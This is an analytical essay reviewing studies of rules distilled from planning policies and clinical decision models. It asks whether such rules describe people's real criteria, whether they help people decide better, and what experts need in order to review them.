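Many researchers, including Hoffman, would say that a rule can be useful without meeting Wang's standard. In Hoffman's view, a scientific model has to make predictions and lead to new ideas to test, but it doesn't have to resemble what happens inside the organism.

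*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that weighted sums of test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters were better than skilled people's intuition at predicting how faculty would later rate graduate students. Even unoptimised weights could beat intuition. An admissions office could use such a formula without believing that anyone thinks that way.

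Wang accepts this as long as the claim is only about prediction. But a predictive rule can mislead someone who uses it to inspect a person's criteria, or to predict what the person will do after something changes. For example, a coach who believes that a player deliberately finishes one branch at a time might explain why the order of the branches doesn't matter. If the player is just clicking on whatever is closest, that advice addresses a belief the player doesn't have, and rearranging the screen would change the clicks more effectively. The coach couldn't discover this from the rule's accurate predictions, because they all come from the old layout.

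### A test that separates two rules

The twins rule is a good candidate for such a test. Human-Interpret's predicates describe a node's place in the tree, not its position on the screen. The algorithm could therefore return "open the twin next" but never "open the nearest end node next", even if people were following the second rule.

Suppose a researcher redraws the tree so that the two end nodes of the left branch are far apart, and an end node of the middle branch is right beside one of them. Lines still show which nodes belong together. Each test round begins with that left end node already open and showing −24. No 48 is visible, so both rules lead to another click, but on different nodes. Neither order earns more points, so wanting more points can't explain the person's choice.

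The table gives the probability of the next click under each rule, assuming people break the rule one time in ten and then click any of the other hidden end nodes. It also includes a player who opens end nodes in random order.

| Rule | The twin, now far away | The nearest end node, on another branch | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin first | 90% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Nearest first | 2.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
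| Any order | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A single click on the twin is 36 times as probable under "twin first" as under "nearest first". But in a layout where the twin is always the nearest hidden end node, the two rules give every click the same probability, so more rounds would not separate them. Ruling out random order ("any order") takes slightly more clicks, because each click on the twin favours "twin first" by a factor of only 4.5. Three in a row favour it by about 91.

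If the person keeps opening the distant twin, the branches matter to them and distance can't be the reason. If they open the nearest node instead, Human-Interpret's description predicted their clicks in the old layout but was wrong about their criterion. Clicks spread evenly over the five nodes would count against both rules, or could mean that the new layout had disrupted a habit. To find out which, the researcher can mix in some rounds with the original layout and see whether the person still opens twins together there.

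Even a clear result for "twin first" would not fully explain the person's reasoning. They might want to finish with one branch before thinking about the next, or they might be following the lines on the screen. A version of the task that hides the lines after a few seconds could distinguish between these explanations.

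## Do people decide better when given the distilled rules?

A rule can help people plan better even if it doesn't describe how they planned before. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with the rules that AI-Interpret found for the three Mouselab environments. They presented each rule as a flowchart.

Each of the first three experiments used one environment. About half of the participants saw the flowchart during ten test rounds, and the others planned without it. The researchers measured click agreement, the share of a person's clicks that the flowchart allows, counting clicks the person left out as errors. They also measured the expected score, the value of the best path given the opened nodes, minus the fees. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which shows the average score of a player who follows the flowchart exactly.

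| Environment | People analysed | Agreement without and with flowchart | Score without and with flowchart | Score of the flowchart itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.25, 36.80 | 39.17 |
| Decreasing variance | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.85, 24.45 | 28.47 |
| Constant variance | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.00, 6.20 | 7.03 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three environments. Scores rose significantly in the environments with increasing and constant variance, but not in the one with decreasing variance (p = .140). With increasing variance, the average score rose by 6.1 points and the median by 3.6, so the flowchart was probably most helpful to people who would otherwise have planned badly.

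The result for decreasing variance is inconclusive. The two averages differ by 1.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.3 to 3.8, so the flowchart may have done nothing or may have helped a fair amount. Skirzyński and colleagues think there was little to gain because people already tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right approach in this environment. But the control group's median was only 76 percent of the optimal score, compared with 83 percent in the increasing environment, so people had plenty of room to improve.

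Agreement also doesn't measure how well someone plans. The flowchart for decreasing variance has no instruction to stop at a 48, so someone who stops there scores about 0.7 points more than the flowchart, but their agreement is only about 77 percent because the clicks they skip count as errors.

### What the participants were paid for

The researchers asked the control groups to maximise their score and the flowchart groups to follow the flowchart, and paid each group a bonus for doing so. This inflates the difference in agreement with the flowchart, since the controls had no reason to match a flowchart they couldn't see. The incentives don't explain the flowchart groups' higher scores in the same way, because those groups earned nothing extra for scoring well.

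The third experiment is less clear because the stakes were also higher for the flowchart group. Its members gained or lost 10 cents with each click, while a typical control participant earned about 8 cents for a whole round. The extra money may have made people more careful in general. A pop-up also told people not to move before they had opened at least three nodes. According to the paper, it appeared in the control group, but its text mentions missing nodes "that the flowchart allows clicking", which would make more sense for the flowchart group. If the flowchart group saw it, the reminder could account for part of the gain.

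This experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about 10 minutes for the first, because participants practised answering the flowchart's questions before the test. The researchers excluded the 20 percent of participants who needed four or more attempts at a quiz. The gain from 4.00 to 6.20 therefore reflects how much the most complex of the three rules can help people who have understood the preparation.

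In all three experiments, the flowchart was available throughout the test, so the results show how well people plan with it but not whether they would remember the strategy without it.

### A weak competitor

The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback. Skirzyński and colleagues recruited 481 people, analysed data from 440, and divided them among the three environments. In each environment, one group had a flowchart. The other was told after each round whether its first move had been right, and had to wait if it had been wrong. The median score across all environments was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the figures pool three tasks with optimal scores of about 40, 30 and 9. The flowchart led to significantly higher scores with increasing variance (p < .001) and constant variance (p = .004), but there was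 no sign of an advantage with decreasing variance (p = .937).

The feedback on moves relied on hindsight and could penalize good planning, so people could learn little about planning from it. For example, a player who found a 48 and sensibly stopped looking could still get a penalty because another path, which they had no reason to check, turned out to be worth slightly more.

The flowchart beat feedback on moves, but other experiments also suggest that such feedback is a weak method to compare against. Callaway and colleagues built a tutor that responds to every click with increasing variance. After a poor click, it makes the learner wait and highlights the nodes they should have considered. In a later test without help, these learners scored 94.4, where 0 is choosing a path at random and 100 is optimal. People who had practised without feedback scored 77.0, and people given feedback on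 their moves did no better, at 73.5.

No experiment here compares a flowchart directly with feedback on every click. Across studies, people with a flowchart averaged about 86 percent of the optimal score on the increasing-variance task, less than the tutor's learners scored from memory. The samples and the amount of practice differed, so this doesn't prove that the tutor is better, but it is a reason to doubt that flowcharts are the best way to teach a strategy.

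### Advice that people could ignore

Becker and colleagues' step-by-step instructions were easier to follow than a flowchart, but scores were not significantly higher (6.6 against 5.5, p = .09). The second experiment is a better test of whether a rule improves decisions, because both groups earned a bonus for good results and the group with instructions was free to ignore them.

The 109 participants did two tasks. In one, they planned a road trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Looking up a hotel price cost $10. Most airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, but one cost $20, and the participants knew such a bargain existed. In the other task, they chose between three mortgages after looking at up to three interest rates. The advice for both tasks came from the rule for increasing variance. For the road trip, the advice was to look up the most distant hotels until the lowest possible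 price appeared.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: share of early look-ups spent on final destinations | 35.1% | 63.8% |
| Road trip: average score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: share of early look-ups spent on long-term rates | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Mortgage: chose the cheapest | 46.8% | 80.7% |

All these differences are statistically significant, and unequal bonuses can't explain them. This is the clearest evidence that a rule distilled from a policy can improve people's decisions while they can see the rule.

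However, the mortgage advice nearly gives away the answer. The cheapest mortgage was always the one whose rates were designed to fall over time, and participants could look at exactly three rates. Someone who followed the advice saw all three long-term rates, and choosing the lowest would have been right about 95 percent of the time. A person who knew the task could have quickly written the same advice. The experiment had no group with handwritten advice, so it can't show what the automatic method adds over handwritten advice. The researchers also used pilot studies to choose the wording that people followed most.

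Becker and colleagues don't know whether people understood the advice or just complied with it. After finding the $20 hotel in one round, people devoted 74.7 percent of their early look-ups in the next round to final destinations, compared with 23.2 percent after other rounds. They may have learned from success, but the figures would differ even if nobody learned anything, because people who already look at final destinations first are the most likely to find the $20 hotel.

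### What people keep when the help is gone

Most tests in which people decide without help evaluate tutors, which teach a policy through practice and don't show learners a written rule. The table gives average scores from five experiments by Callaway and colleagues, on the same scale from 0 to 100. Participants received no feedback during the tests.

| Test | Practised with feedback on every click | Practised with feedback on moves | Practised without feedback |
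|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, increasing variance | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning, right after practice | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Same task, constant variance | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip, right after practice | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The benefit carried over to a larger problem and lasted at least 24 hours, but it shrank when the task looked different. In the road-trip task, people taught by the tutor did better than those who had practised without feedback, but not significantly better than those who had received feedback on their moves. Almost all of the tutor's learners had learned to start from the end in the original task, yet they did so in only 46.3 percent of road trips, by checking an airport hotel first. Participants did both tasks in one sitting, so Callaway and colleagues expect even less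 transfer in everyday life.

In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it was no longer especially useful. They seem to have learned where to click without learning why. A tutor that reacts only to clicks can't teach the difference between "open end nodes" and "open nodes that could hide a 48" when both rules lead to the same clicks. A written rule could include the reason. Callaway and colleagues planned to add such descriptions to their tutor but didn't test them.

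Giving people the right answer may not be enough either if they have no reason to use it. In another experiment, learners who saw which nodes they should have clicked, but didn't have to wait after mistakes, scored 71.8 in the later test. Learners without any feedback scored 75.8, and those who got both the information and the wait scored 87.5. The information was only about single clicks, so a general rule might work better.

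*Encouraging far-sightedness with automatically generated descriptions of optimal planning strategies* (2021) is the closest test of whether people can apply a written strategy to another task. Training with procedural descriptions improved planning in a similar task from a different domain, but the effect on more naturalistic financial decisions wasn't statistically significant. The advice did help in the later mortgage experiment, but it was on the screen and written for mortgages, so participants didn't have to recognise that a strategy learned elsewhere applied.

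### A rule that is easy to write and hard to discover

*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) applies the tutoring approach to a harder problem, modelled on a choice that a financial institution in Iran once faced. The learner has to choose one of five projects. Six experts can rate each project from 1 to 5 on six criteria, but each rating costs money, and the learner may ask for at most five. An algorithm called MGPS estimates how much each question would improve the decision and asks the most valuable one. The researchers inspected its choices and found this strategy:

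1. Ask expert 2, one of the two most reliable, to rate a project on the most important criterion.
2. If the rating is below 5, repeat step 1 with another project.
3. If it is 5, ask expert 6 for a second opinion on the same criterion.
4. If that is also 5, choose the project. Otherwise return to step 1 with another project.

Participants in the tutored group never saw these steps. In ten practice rounds, they chose between questions the tutor suggested, and it told them whether they had picked a good one. The first rounds had two projects and few options, and the last three had all five projects and nine options. The experiment had 301 participants in three groups, one with the tutor, one without, and one with a fake tutor that gave random feedback.

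In ten test rounds without help, the tutored group's questions matched the strategy 42.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.2 percent for people who had no tutor and 26.6 percent for people who had the fake tutor. On a scale where random questioning scores 0, the tutored group scored 0.33, the other two groups scored close to 0, and MGPS scored 1.17. The tutor helped, but it closed less than a third of the gap between untutored people and MGPS.

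The tutored group learned some steps much better than others. They started with a good question in 56 percent of rounds, compared with 33 percent for the untutored group. Both groups moved on after a disappointing rating in 65 percent of the rounds that started well. After a top rating, the tutored group asked for a second opinion in only 11 percent of such rounds, and the untutored group in 7 percent.

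Step 3 takes one sentence to explain, so it seems well suited to a written rule. A learner practising with feedback meets the situation it covers only after a top rating and has to work out which feature of that situation matters. No group in the experiment read the steps, so the results don't show whether reading them would have solved the problem.

### One tip instead of a whole rule

A complete rule tells people much that they already know. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the single tip that would help people most. (Osbert Bastani also worked on VIPER, the method that weights states by the cost of a mistake.) A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The algorithm goes through recorded rounds and gives each candidate tip the value

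value(tip) = average over rounds of Σₜ Q*(sₜ, aₜ′)

Here aₜ′ is the tip's action if the tip applies in state sₜ, and otherwise the action the player took. Q* is the expected result of taking a given action and then playing optimally. Correcting a mistake that wastes one step in half of all rounds saves 0.5 steps per round, while correcting one that wastes six steps in a fifth of rounds saves 1.2, so the algorithm would address the rarer mistake. The calculation assumes that a tip doesn't greatly change which situations players get into.

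The participants, recruited online, managed a virtual kitchen. They assigned chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who worked at different speeds, and tried to finish four burgers as quickly as possible. Bastani and colleagues first recorded 355 people playing without tips. They then gave 2,328 others either no tip or one of three: the algorithm's tip, one chosen by experienced players, or one from a simpler method that looked for frequent differences from the optimal policy.

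In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip, "server should cook twice", was correct but surprising, because the server cooks slowly. Experienced players recommended that the server cook once. The simpler method produced "sous-chef should plate twice", which is also part of the optimal policy.

With the algorithm's tip, people finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, and 19 percent of them achieved the optimal 34, compared with fewer than 1 percent in every other group. The tip about plating was correct, but it made people slower than having no tip. It concerned a late step and didn't address the delay in cooking. Those who got it didn't work out the cooking themselves, though people who got the cooking tip often worked out the plating.

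Any method that shortens a policy can produce a rule that matches part of the optimal policy perfectly but still does harm if the learner doesn't know the rest. Fidelity measures can't detect this harm because it depends on what people do in the situations the rule leaves out.

In a follow-up with 1,496 participants, Bastani and colleagues also tested whether paying people to follow the tip would help. The payments applied only to the first two rounds after the chef left. They raised compliance in the last round by 18 percent, but people finished only 0.4 steps sooner. Telling people that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 8 percent but did not significantly affect their speed. These results are a reason for caution about the agreement figures in the flowchart experiments, since payment can make people follow a rule more closely without much improving their performance.

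Nothing in the kitchen was random, and players repeated the same puzzle with the tip on the screen. Their progress shows that they could build on the tip, but not that they could manage a different kitchen. Problems that employees face at work motivated the study, but it didn't test employees doing their own jobs.

### Understanding an agent is a different test

Several recent studies test whether people understand an artificial agent's policy, which is easier to measure than whether they decide better themselves. In *ReShap* (2026), participants read a policy for an Atari game and predict the agent's next move. They also watch clips of the original and the readable policy and rate how much they trust each. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants judge explanations of two simulated rescue robots and predict the robots' next moves. *Explainable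 Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that tested whether explanations helped them recognise why an agent failed.

These tests are useful for someone who has to supervise an agent, but they don't show whether a reader would plan better, because people can predict an agent's move from a rule without choosing to use the rule themselves. In the road-trip experiment, people had two sentences of advice in front of them and a financial incentive to follow it, but on average only half of their look-ups agreed with it.

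### Finding out which rule a learner already follows

A tutor could also infer the learner's own rule and correct what is wrong with it. Suppose two people in the project-selection task never ask for a second opinion. One believes a top rating from the best expert is enough and chooses the project at once. The other wants to hear about as many projects as possible and moves on to the next. A tutor that doesn't infer their rules would tell both that they should have asked expert 6. But the first needs to learn that even the best expert can be wrong, and the second that a top rating makes a project worth a closer look. Recording what each does after a top rating would reveal the difference.

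The tools for such a diagnosis partly exist. The Computational Microscope matches each round to a known strategy, but Jain and colleagues used it on recorded data after the experiment, not to choose a learner's next feedback. Skirzyński and colleagues present Human-Interpret as a tool for scientists, and it describes groups of rounds rather than one student.

The kitchen study comes closest to a tested version of the idea. Its algorithm finds which difference between people's choices and the optimal policy hurts performance most, and telling people about that difference improved their results. But the algorithm analyzes earlier players as a group and gives everyone the same tip. It also identifies what people should do differently without inferring what they believed.

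*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) builds on a teaching method that responds to misconceptions. The learner sees gradually harder demonstrations of a robot's policy and gets remedial lessons on whatever they misunderstood the first time. The teacher can check misconceptions about the robot's behavior against its policy, but a tutor working on a person's own planning has to infer that person's rule from a few choices.

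None of these studies compares a tutor that infers the learner's own planning rule with one that uses only the right answer. A tutor that infers the rule would also need to allow for errors in its diagnosis. In simulations, the Computational Microscope mislabelled one round in five, so a tutor that reacted to every label would regularly correct mistakes the learner hadn't made. The tutor could instead wait until several rounds pointed to the same rule, or set a problem on which the likely rules lead to different clicks.

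## What can an expert learn by reviewing someone's rules?

A tutor that inferred a learner's rule could correct it without anyone else reading it. But in fields such as medicine, a specialist may want to read a colleague's rules. The specialist might want to understand the colleague's criteria well enough to predict when the colleague would order a test. Another aim might be to judge whether the criteria are sound, which takes medical knowledge that the rules don't contain. The specialist might also be looking for individual decisions that depart from a standard, such as a guideline or usual practice.

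INTERPOLE shows decisions as regions in a triangle of beliefs, and POETREE is a decision tree that changes between visits. The studies of these models cover these tasks unevenly. Both included surveys that asked clinicians to compare how clear the models were, and a few clinicians also volunteered opinions on whether the medicine made sense. The studies used the models, not the clinicians, to search for departures, and the surveys didn't ask clinicians whether the flagged decisions were mistakes.

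### Which description do clinicians prefer?

Hüyük and colleagues consulted nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. Each saw a short presentation on the Alzheimer's data, beliefs and rewards, then answered two multiple-choice questions without knowing which method the researchers had developed.

For the first question, the clinicians saw one patient's history in three forms: the latest results and decision, the full list of results and decisions, and a path through INTERPOLE's triangle. All nine preferred the path. For the second question, they compared two pictures of the policy for ordering brain scans. One divided the triangle into regions, and the other showed a reward function, meaning how much the doctor supposedly values each action in each disease state. Seven preferred the regions and two the reward function. This result is weaker than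 the first, because if all nine had chosen at random, at least seven would have picked the regions about 9 percent of the time.

For each survey question, the clinicians read a hypothesis about the decisions and chose the picture that expressed it most readily. They didn't have to discover the hypothesis, predict a decision for a new patient or find an error. The survey therefore shows that they liked the triangle as an illustration, but not that they could use it to work out a colleague's criteria.

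Some of the preference may also have been for pictures in general. One clinician wrote that any diagram is better than none, and another always prefers pictures to tables. Four of the nine were unsure how the researchers had calculated the triangle's dots or boundary, what the scale on its sides meant, or what a move across it stood for. One of them also pointed out that patients normally progress from healthy to mild impairment to dementia, whereas the triangle joins "healthy" directly to "dementia". The same clinician found the path the clearest of the three histories but noted that it contained the least data.

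### A clear picture of a false claim

One clinician's answer shows that a false hypothesis can still be expressed clearly. The hypothesis in the first question was that a brain scan had made a diagnosis of mild impairment more likely. The clinician chose the triangle as the best expression of this "(false) hypothesis" and added, "I really like the triangles".

The clinician cited a 2020 Cochrane review, which concluded that these scans aren't accurate enough to be a useful extra test for early dementia. International guidelines recommend them to exclude other causes of the symptoms, including some that need surgery. The clinician thought the patient's impairment had become apparent from a dementia score that worsened over several visits and reached 3.0 at month 24. A slight worsening had probably prompted the doctor to order the scan.

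The clinician needed the guidelines and the patient's actual scores to make this objection. The path alone would not have been enough, because INTERPOLE updates its beliefs using the scan result and the dementia score together, so a jump in belief at a visit with a scan could come from either. A researcher could use the model to help separate the two by keeping the score fixed, changing the scan result and seeing how far the belief moves.

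The objection also shows that the model lacks states for some of the things doctors test for. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a tumour, a clear result may be very useful, but INTERPOLE has no state for "tumour" and so can't represent what the doctor learned. A reviewer could easily conclude that such a scan was wasted.

### What counts as a late or needless scan?

Hüyük and colleagues used INTERPOLE to look for late diagnoses. They counted a diagnosis as late if the doctor didn't order a scan at a visit where ordering one was more likely under the model, and a scan at a later visit then led to a diagnosis with at least 90 percent confidence. In one example, a patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one. The scan at the third visit made impairment nearly certain, and the researchers argue that the doctor could have known this 12 months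 earlier.

They also looked for uninformative scans, meaning those whose result barely changed the model's beliefs and for which no other result would have changed them much either. The second condition matters because a scan can be worth ordering even if it only confirms what the doctor expected. For one patient, two scans that seemed redundant were not uninformative by this definition, because the dementia score had been a weak sign of impairment and a different scan result could have changed the beliefs sharply.

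| Patients | Late diagnoses | Uninformative scans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| Over 75 | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| With a genetic risk factor (apoE4) | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| With signs of impairment or dementia at the first visit | 9.3% | 26.1% |
| Women | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Men | 6.0% | 19.8% |

These figures depend heavily on the definitions. A change in belief counts as "small" if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average change, so some scans will nearly always qualify, even in a clinic that orders very few. The figures for women and men also conflict with another table in the paper. Women made up 45.4 percent of the patients, so at the rates above they should account for half of the late diagnoses. In the other table, their share is 39 percent, which would make late diagnoses more common among men, so a hospital could not tell from the two tables which group waits longer.

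Pace and colleagues looked for visits where POETREE predicted a scan with 90 percent certainty but the doctor didn't order one. These made up 8.4 percent of the data. The researchers suggest that the doctors' decisions in these visits may have been flawed, because the model's predictions were confident and well calibrated, meaning its probabilities matched how often doctors ordered scans.

But even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 90 percent is wrong one time in ten. For ordinary misses to make up 8.4 percent of all visits, the model would have to be this confident at no fewer than 84 percent of visits. If it was confident less often, its probabilities were too high for these visits, and the argument from calibration fails. A reviewer would need to know how many confident predictions the model made before treating any miss as a doctor's error.

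More accurate models can also help check the flags. Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each combination of patient conditions at each visit and reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the scan task (0.5 is guessing), well above INTERPOLE and POETREE. The more accurate model may predict quite well a decision that either of those two flags as unusual. In that case, the flag reflects the weaker model's poor fit rather than an unusual choice by the doctor.

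A learned policy also describes what doctors usually do, so a departure from it is unusual but not necessarily wrong. A guideline is a better standard for judging care. Pace and colleagues compared their tree with a published guideline and found that both recommend further investigation only until the diagnosis is confirmed. One of the surveyed clinicians also helped them turn the guideline into a tree, which they used as the starting point for training. This made training 1.4 times faster and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.62.

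If the guideline and the doctors' policy were in the same form, an expert could compare them branch by branch. For this comparison, it would be safer to train the policy without the guideline, because a tree that starts as a copy of the guideline may keep parts that the doctors don't follow. Those leftover parts would hide the departures the expert is looking for.

### When the clearest model predicts badly

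Pace and colleagues surveyed five practising UK clinicians of varying seniority, who didn't know which method was the researchers' own. The clinicians gave each of four models a score out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. The AUROC figures come from the researchers' own runs.

| Model | Clarity, out of 10 | AUROC for ordering scans |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that uses only the current visit | 9.3 | 0.53 |
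| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The clearest model was barely better than guessing, and it scored 0.50 on the antibiotics task. The neural network unsurprisingly scored very low for clarity, because the clinicians were shown its summary of each patient's history as eight unexplained numbers.

The clinicians rated how well they understood the simple tree, not whether they believed it, so this result doesn't show that the tree misled anyone. It does show that a high clarity score is no reason to trust a model. The clinicians said POETREE's flowchart was the closest to their own approach of ruling out possibilities one by one. That familiarity helps them read a tree, but it could also make a wrong tree more convincing.

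The most readable version of POETREE keeps only one input in each question, which makes it slightly less accurate than the version in the table (an AUROC of 0.59 instead of 0.62). This simplification can also leave contradictory questions, such as a branch for patients with a small hippocampus that then splits off patients without one. Pace and colleagues remove these branches afterwards. A reviewer who saw them might think the doctor was inconsistent, when the contradiction came from the fitting.

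Specialist knowledge doesn't fully protect against such mistakes, because it also helps people think of reasons for a pattern. Deuschel and colleagues found that higher potassium made doctors more likely to start antibiotics. They connected this to low sodium, a known marker of infection, but sodium wasn't among the model's seven measurements. Their medical explanation of why doctors stopped antibiotics for a group of patients with high creatinine is also plausible, but the training data contained only seven observations for that group.

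The two surveys covered clarity and preference, so they provide no evidence on whether clinicians would reject an appealing model after seeing its error figures. They might, and an AUROC of 0.53 should make anyone cautious. But a single figure can look respectable even when the rule is wrong about exactly the point the reviewer cares about, as an example from Mouselab-MDP shows.

### A rule without its stopping condition

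Suppose an expert receives this rule for someone who has played 30 rounds with increasing variance: "Open an end node, then its twin. Continue with the next pair until all six end nodes are open." The expert knows that no reward is higher than 48 and concludes that the person always inspects too many nodes, paying for clicks even after finding a 48.

In fact, the person opens end nodes in pairs but stops as soon as a 48 appears. The rule is modelled on Strategy 6 from Human-Interpret, which probably lost its stopping condition when the algorithm discarded demonstrations. The table compares what this person's record would contain, on average, with the records of two other players, one who always finishes a pair before deciding whether to stop and one who always opens all six end nodes.

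| In 30 rounds | Stops at a 48 | Finishes the pair, then stops if it held a 48 | Always opens all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 99 | 113 | 180 |
| Clicks made after a 48 was visible | 0 | 14 | 81 |
| Rounds that end with an end node still hidden | 23 | 21 | 0 |
| Steps that agree with the expert's rule | 82% | 86% | 100% |

The number of clicks alone is enough to refute the expert's conclusion. The person made 99 clicks, but someone who always opened all six end nodes would have made 180. Clicks made after a 48 was visible are even more informative because they measure over-inspection directly, and the person made none.

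The agreement figure is much less helpful. In all 23 disagreements, the person stopped at a 48 when the rule required another click. The 82 percent figure does not show this pattern, and could be read as a fairly good description with some random slips. If the figure counted only clicks and not decisions to stop, agreement would be 100 percent and the mistake would not show up at all.

Skirzyński and colleagues report an agreement of 0.61 for the real Strategy 6, which is a stronger warning. A missing instruction to stop at a 48 would lower agreement only to about 0.82, so something else must also be wrong. If people disagreed with the rule only by stopping early, each round could contain at most one disagreement. Disagreement could then reach 39 percent only if rounds averaged no more than about 1.6 clicks. Rounds that short would mean either that these people often inspected too little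 or that a 48 turned up early in many of the group's rounds, and in both cases "they always over-inspect" would be wrong. If the rounds were longer, people must have clicked on nodes that the rule doesn't allow, and the expert would need to see which ones.

The wording of the rule can cause a different mistake. In the main table of Skirzyński and colleagues, the second step of Strategy 6 is to open end nodes as long as the previous node was their sibling, and to repeat this as long as possible. Taken literally, this step ends after one pair of siblings because no hidden sibling remains, but the summary in the same table describes opening all the end nodes. The steps in the main table omit an instruction to return to step 1, which the appendix includes. The appendix uses the wording without that instruction for another strategy, which opens just two siblings. An expert who read only the steps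 in the main table could therefore conclude that people who use Strategy 6 inspect too little.

### What should accompany the rule?

The expert in this example would need to know the share of decisions that the rule matches, separately for clicks and stops. For the person who stops at a 48, the rule matches every click but only about seven of the 30 decisions to stop. The expert would see the problem immediately from these two figures, but not from the combined figure of 82 percent.

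A few complete rounds in which the person's choices didn't match the rule would then show what the rule was missing. After seeing three or four rounds that ended with a 48, most readers would guess the stopping condition. The examples should also include what the person could see at each step, just as the clinician used the patient's scores to reject the hypothesis about the brain scan.

The expert also needs to see an example from each group of demonstrations that the algorithm discarded, because a single example of stopping after a 48 could reveal the omission. But these demonstrations are simulations of the fitted policy, so the expert should also see the person's own rounds that most resemble them. Otherwise the expert might correct the description of a model that didn't match the person.

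Comparing rival rules helps the expert decide how to repair the description. The obvious rival here is Strategy 1, which is to open end nodes in pairs and stop at a 48. It would match all of the person's steps in the example. Its published agreement is much higher than that of Strategy 6, but Skirzyński and colleagues calculated each figure on a different group of rounds. The difference could come from the groups as well as the rules, so both rules need to be tested on the same rounds. The comparison should also include the rule the expert first believed, because some people do open every end node. Human-Interpret found a version of that strategy in which the order doesn't matter, and the list that researchers compiled by hand includes a counterpart.

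Finally, the list of available predicates shows what the rule could have contained. Human-Interpret's predicates can express stopping at a 48, but none refers to elapsed time or the number of rounds played. If someone stopped because they were tired or in a hurry, the rule could not include that reason.

When a rule contains an "until" condition, the expert should check how often it held, because Human-Interpret's settings allow the algorithm to choose a condition that conflicts with up to half of the demonstrations. A rule such as "open end nodes until a 48 appears" should come with separate counts of the rounds in which the person stopped at a 48, stopped earlier, or kept clicking after seeing one.
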